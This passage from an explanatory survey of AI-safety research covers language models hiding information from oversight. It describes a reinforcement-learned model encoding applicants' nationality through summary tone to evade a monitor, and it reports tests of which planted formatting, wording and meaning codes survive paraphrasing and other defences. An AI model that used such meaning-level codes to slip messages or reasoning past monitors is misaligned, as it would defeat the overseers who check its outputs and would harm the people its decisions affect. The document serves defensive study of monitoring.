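STIFLE does this in all directions at once. If Δ̄ is the average update and S is the matrix that describes how the updates vary and covary, the estimated trait direction is

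û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

To suppress the trait in a student with update Δ, the developer subtracts α⟨Δ, û⟩û from the student's weights, where ⟨Δ, û⟩ is the update's component along the estimated direction û. Setting α = 0 changes nothing, and setting α = 1 removes that component.

Egan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ten tasks, including number lists, code, mathematics, lists of minerals and summaries of news stories. For each test, they estimated the trait from nine tasks and tried to remove it from a student trained on the tenth. The published results cover owls and butterflies on five tasks. In each case, some value of α between 0 and 1 removed the preference without harming task performance.

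Larger values of α helped to identify the trait. With α between about 5 and 8, the model began to mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. The developer could notice this without having suspected a preference for animals. The model's ability to do its task had already dropped sharply by then, and at still higher values it wrote nonsense, so these values are useful only for diagnosis.

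The calculation always produces some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait. If the same skill appeared in every update, the direction could reflect that skill instead of a trait. The method could also miss a trait that appeared only in certain situations, because the updates would not share it evenly. Egan and colleagues gave their teacher the same instruction in every task, which favours the method, and tested only one model with a small LoRA adapter.

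To use STIFLE, the developer needs access to the student's weights and enough computing power to train a separate copy on each dataset. Paraphrasing requires neither, but it has to remove the trait from every dataset before training. STIFLE works after training and relies on what the datasets have in common, so it might also catch a trait carried by the text's meaning, if the trait changes the weights in the same way each time. Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE only on data they had filtered to remove references to the animal, and they did not compare it with paraphrasing.

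## Messages carried by what a text says

A trait that survives paraphrasing is probably carried by the meaning of the training data. A writer can also deliberately hide a message in a text's meaning, through the choice of facts, examples and framing. A faithful paraphraser has to keep those choices, so it also keeps the message.

What counts as meaning depends on the reader. A loan officer who wants figures would read "a surplus of $4,000" and "a surplus of only $4,000" as the same fact, but for someone who wants the writer's opinion, "only" is part of the content. A paraphraser told to preserve tone will keep the "only" in some form, along with any hidden message it carries.

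### How tone came to stand for nationality

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, which learned such a code without being instructed to. The model processed invented loan applications in two steps. It first summarized the relevant factors without giving a decision, then decided whether to accept the application after seeing only its own summary. A second copy of Gemini read the summaries and deducted points from any that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

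The researchers labelled each application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" if not, then reversed 30% of the labels at random. They then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and all the others English. Finances therefore predicted the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A model gained 1 point for a right decision and lost 1 point for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

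With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The researchers then changed the nationality in each application but kept the original label. The model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality.

One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the summary said she had "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and called teaching a stable profession. When she was English, the summary said her expenses left "very little disposable income" and recommended checking her employment history. Other summaries made an applicant look worse by noting the absence of information, such as a credit history, that no application in the dataset included.

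In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned points. The model still conveyed nationality indirectly instead of mentioning it. They think it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. A penalty on open reasoning can encourage a hidden code, as in Skaf and colleagues' experiments, but removing the penalty doesn't guarantee that the model will reason openly.

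### Unwanted but not secret

Any capable reader can respond to a gloomy summary. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the summaries to a copy of Gemini without the loan training. At first, this copy scored almost as well as the trained model, but the gap grew until it scored only about half as much, which suggests that the code had become harder for an untrained model to read.

Anwar and colleagues reproduced the early stage with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model didn't learn to use tone on its own, so they first rewarded it for writing positively about Welsh applicants and negatively about English ones. After further training on the loan task, both this model and the original Qwen model made the right decision about 88% of the time when they saw the summaries. The original model gained about twice as much from the summaries, so the steganographic gap was negative.

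Neither model could identify the applicant's nationality from the summary, with accuracies of 44% and 46%, no better than guessing. They could tell from the tone which decision to make, but not the reason for it. A bank that had banned the use of nationality in loan decisions would still have a serious problem, and a test for secret information would not detect it. Farquhar and colleagues' test, which changes only the nationality, would detect it if the bank already suspected that nationality mattered.

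Farquhar and colleagues addressed the problem by changing the training. Their method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), rewards each step according to an overseer's view of that step alone, so a summary is no longer rewarded for leading to a good decision. With MONA, the model wrote more neutral summaries and scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. The tone code returned when the researchers instead scored each summary by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it.

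The remedy also keeps a model from learning good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Only whoever trains the model can use this remedy, so a bank that buys its summarizer from another company can only work with the text.

### Six codes and two paraphrasers

Anwar and colleagues adapted the loan task to find out which kinds of code paraphrasing removes. In their version, the right decision was always to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones, but deciding by finances still gave the right answer about 70% of the time. They designed two codes that used formatting, two that used wording and two that used meaning.

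In the first meaning code, the summary of an English applicant was neutral and covered only what was in the application. The summary of a Welsh applicant was a sceptical memo with headings such as "Credit History" or "Collateral", although the application contained nothing about these subjects. In the second code, the summaries interpreted the same facts differently. They treated a master's degree as a sign of "strong analytical ability" in an English applicant, but as a reason to question whether a Welsh applicant was overqualified.

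For each code, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about 2,500 summaries with the rule in its instructions. The researchers removed summaries that broke the rule or alluded to nationality. They then trained a copy of the model on the rest without showing it the rule, so that it learned to write coded summaries and make decisions from them.

The original Qwen model did the paraphrasing, with either mild or aggressive instructions. Under the mild instructions, adapted from those Roger used on Claude's reasoning, it was to standardize the phrasing but keep every detail and the exact structure. Under the aggressive ones, it was to assume that any surface feature, from spacing to sentence length, might contain a code, and to choose all of these features afresh while preserving the tone and every fact, nuance and hedge.

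Each paraphraser rewrote 1,000 new summaries per code. The table shows how often the receiver then made the right decision, averaged over three training runs.

| Code | Type | No paraphrase | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | Formatting | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed list | Formatting | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | Wording | 100% | 84% | 38% |
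| Active or passive sentences | Wording | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | Meaning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser fully disrupted only the code based on active and passive sentences. That code produced awkward English, such as "An annual salary of $50,000 is earned by the applicant", which a model is likely to reword without being told to.

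The formatting codes survived partly because the mild instructions required the same structure. The paraphrasers also followed their instructions unevenly. In the published samples, one dashed list became numbered and another stayed dashed, although the mild instructions called for numbered lists. One sample stayed entirely in lower case even though the aggressive instructions called for conventional capitalization. A short program that gave all headings the same capitalization and all lists the same marker would easily have removed both codes.

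No such program exists for the meaning codes. After aggressive paraphrasing, 83% of the pairs of neighbouring words in summaries that used the code based on interpretation were new, but the receiver was still right every time. One rewrite kept the praise for the master's degree but changed the wording, calling it a "graduate-level academic qualification" that showed "advanced problem-solving capabilities". A rewritten memo lost the heading "Credit History" but kept the complaint that the application lacked details of the applicant's credit background. The paraphraser had followed its instructions in both cases.

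### What heavier rewriting damaged

Anwar and colleagues used the Qwen model to compare 100 originals per code with their paraphrases. The model classified 3% of the mild paraphrases and 16% of the aggressive ones as having lost or changed content. For the "employment" and "job" code, it classified 24% of the aggressive paraphrases this way.

The most striking error changed "Annual expenses: $18,742" to "Monthly expenditures: 18,742 USD", which made the applicant's expenses twelve times as high. A program that checked whether the rewrite kept every figure would have missed this, because the number was the same. Another rewrite turned 12 years of self-employment into "a decade and a half". A third left out a section about an applicant's 16 years in the same job.

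The 16% is only a rough estimate, since a model made the judgements and some of its objections look trivial. In one summary it marked as damaged, the paraphraser's main change was to write the dollar amounts in words. The effect on loan decisions is better evidence. Anwar and colleagues trained a sentinel on ordinary summaries and tested it on 2,000 others, none of which contained a code.

| Summaries | Right decisions overall | Right when the applicant should be accepted | Right when the applicant should be rejected |
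|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Mild paraphrase | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressive paraphrase | 66% | 74% | 59% |

The overall drop of 3 percentage points does not show that decisions shifted toward acceptance. Aggressive paraphrasing often replaced exact figures with vaguer descriptions or left them out, which weakened the evidence against applicants whose expenses exceeded their income. A bank that used this paraphraser to prevent discrimination would approve more loans that it should have refused, even if its summarizer had never used a code.

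A more capable paraphraser would probably make fewer such errors, but capability alone doesn't prevent them. Dineen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, to paraphrase security updates, and some of its rewrites also changed the facts. One changed logs that were available to logs under active review.

### The gap before and after paraphrasing

Anwar and colleagues also compared the receiver with the sentinel on the coded summaries. The table shows the receiver's advantage in percentage points.

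| Code | No paraphrase | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Numbered or dashed list | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Active or passive sentences | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 28 | 29 | 30 |

A sentinel that relies on finances should be right about 70% of the time, so a receiver that is always right should have an advantage of about 30 points. The heading code gave a larger advantage, mainly because of its unfamiliar style. The memo code also did, because its invented risk categories misled the sentinel, which was right only 52% of the time, while the receiver ignored them. Letting the sentinel rewrite the memos in its own style didn't help.

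The gap barely changed for the two meaning codes under either paraphraser, so the message survived. The sentinel's accuracy changed by at most 2.7 points between versions, so the larger changes in the table came from the receiver.

The last code uses favourable or unfavourable language, much like the tone code in the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, but only the last code produced a positive gap. The difference may lie in the sentinels. In the earlier experiment, the sentinel was an ordinary model, and the tone swayed its decisions. In the six-code test, the sentinel had been trained on uncoded summaries and probably learned to give more weight to finances. The last code also limited praise and criticism to education and occupation.

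### How far the results reach

Anwar and colleagues planted the codes in a single invented task, and each code followed one clear rule. Codes that arise in training may be fainter and easier to disrupt, but they may also combine several features, which could make them harder to remove.

The paraphraser was the same model that the sender and receiver were trained from, so it was not independent of them. An unrelated model might have removed more of the wording codes.

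The researchers also didn't train new receivers on the paraphrased text. This makes the results for formatting and wording less conclusive, but not the finding that both meaning codes survived paraphrasing, because the original receivers could still decode them.

### Rewriting aimed at a suspected pattern

A defender who suspects a particular pattern can tell the rewriter to remove it, even though it is part of the text's meaning. *Conceptual Steganography* tested this defense and found that it narrowed the channel without closing it.

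The bank could tell its rewriter to report an applicant's education and occupation but delete any opinion about them. If the rewriter did this perfectly, it would remove the code based on praise and doubt, because the same facts would remain for both nationalities. Anwar and colleagues did not test such a rewriter. It would also delete useful opinions, such as a warning that an applicant's seasonal work may not provide a steady income. Other choices, such as which facts the summary includes, could still carry a hidden message.

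The defender also has to find the pattern. In the loan task, an auditor can change only the nationality and compare the two summaries, because the auditor already knows which secret to look for. With a chain of thought, there may be no obvious fact to change, and a habit that looks suspicious may help the model reason, so removing it could make the answers worse.

### Writing the text again from the task

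In re-sampling, a clean model would summarize each application with the nationality deleted. The new summary could still reveal something about nationality through any remaining facts that correlate with it, as place of work might, but the first model would have no influence over what it revealed.

That holds only if the suspect model didn't write the task description or choose the documents to include.

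The bank may lose very little by discarding the first model's version of a routine loan summary. The loss is larger when a strong model has solved a hard problem, as in Roger and Greenblatt's regeneration test. Re-sampling is therefore most useful for text that many models can write well.

### Leaving fewer choices

A defender can also limit the sender's choices. Besides nationality, each application in Farquhar and colleagues' dataset gave six facts that varied between applicants: age, gender, income, expenses, education and occupation. If a summary mentions any three of them, the sender can choose from 20 combinations, enough to carry 4.3 bits. A form that always includes all six, copied directly from the application, removes that choice.

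The form loses its protection if it includes a field for the model's judgement. A risk rating from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits, and one bit is enough to convey nationality. The favourable or unfavourable tone that the form removed would return as a number. The bank could calculate the rating with a fixed formula instead, but it would then lose the model's assessment of anything the formula left out.

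The most restrictive option is to make every message identical. When Dineen and colleagues replaced free-form messages between agents with one standard reply, the receiver's success at identifying a confidential fact fell to about chance. But an unchanging reply also gives an honest receiver no information about the case at hand. A short list of fixed messages, as in Pandey and colleagues' routing test, is less restrictive.

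Similarly, if a tutoring model must always explain percentages with a shop discount, its choice of example can't carry a message, but it also can't switch to football results for a pupil who would understand those better. Explanations adapted to their readers vary, and a rewriter can't easily tell whether a variation helps the reader or carries a hidden message.

### Why code and expert work are hard cases

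*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much models damage specialized documents when editing them. The study gave 19 models real files from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. A model made a change, such as splitting a ledger into expense categories, and then reversed it in a separate session, which would have restored the original if the model had made no errors.

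After one such round trip, the three best models scored 94% to 97% for how closely the result matched the original, and after ten, 72% to 81%. The errors were few but often severe. These edits were harder than paraphrasing, and the models date from early 2026 or before, so a single paraphrase by a current model should do less harm. Still, an error in a crystal structure or a financial statement can be serious, and a reader without the original may not notice it.

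Python code was the exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly through all ten round trips. Even the best model did so in only 11 of the 52 fields. Developers can also run a rewritten program to see whether it still works. Damage from rewriting may therefore be a smaller problem for code than the choices that rewriting leaves in place.

Even with standard names and layout, code reflects its author's choice of algorithm, library and ways of handling unusual input. To remove those choices, a canonicalizer would have to detect when two differently built programs do the same job, and no general method can do this for every pair of programs. A clean model could rewrite the program from its specification and tests, but the new version might pass every test and still be slower, less secure or wrong on inputs the tests didn't cover.

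Much of the value of expert writing comes from choices that could also carry a message, such as which precedents a lawyer's memo selects or which symptoms a medical report treats as important. A fixed form would have to anticipate every fact that might matter. A clean model could replace the text only if it had the same expertise and evidence. Unless a rewriter looking for suspicious choices could tell an unusual insight from a signal, it would have to keep both or delete both.
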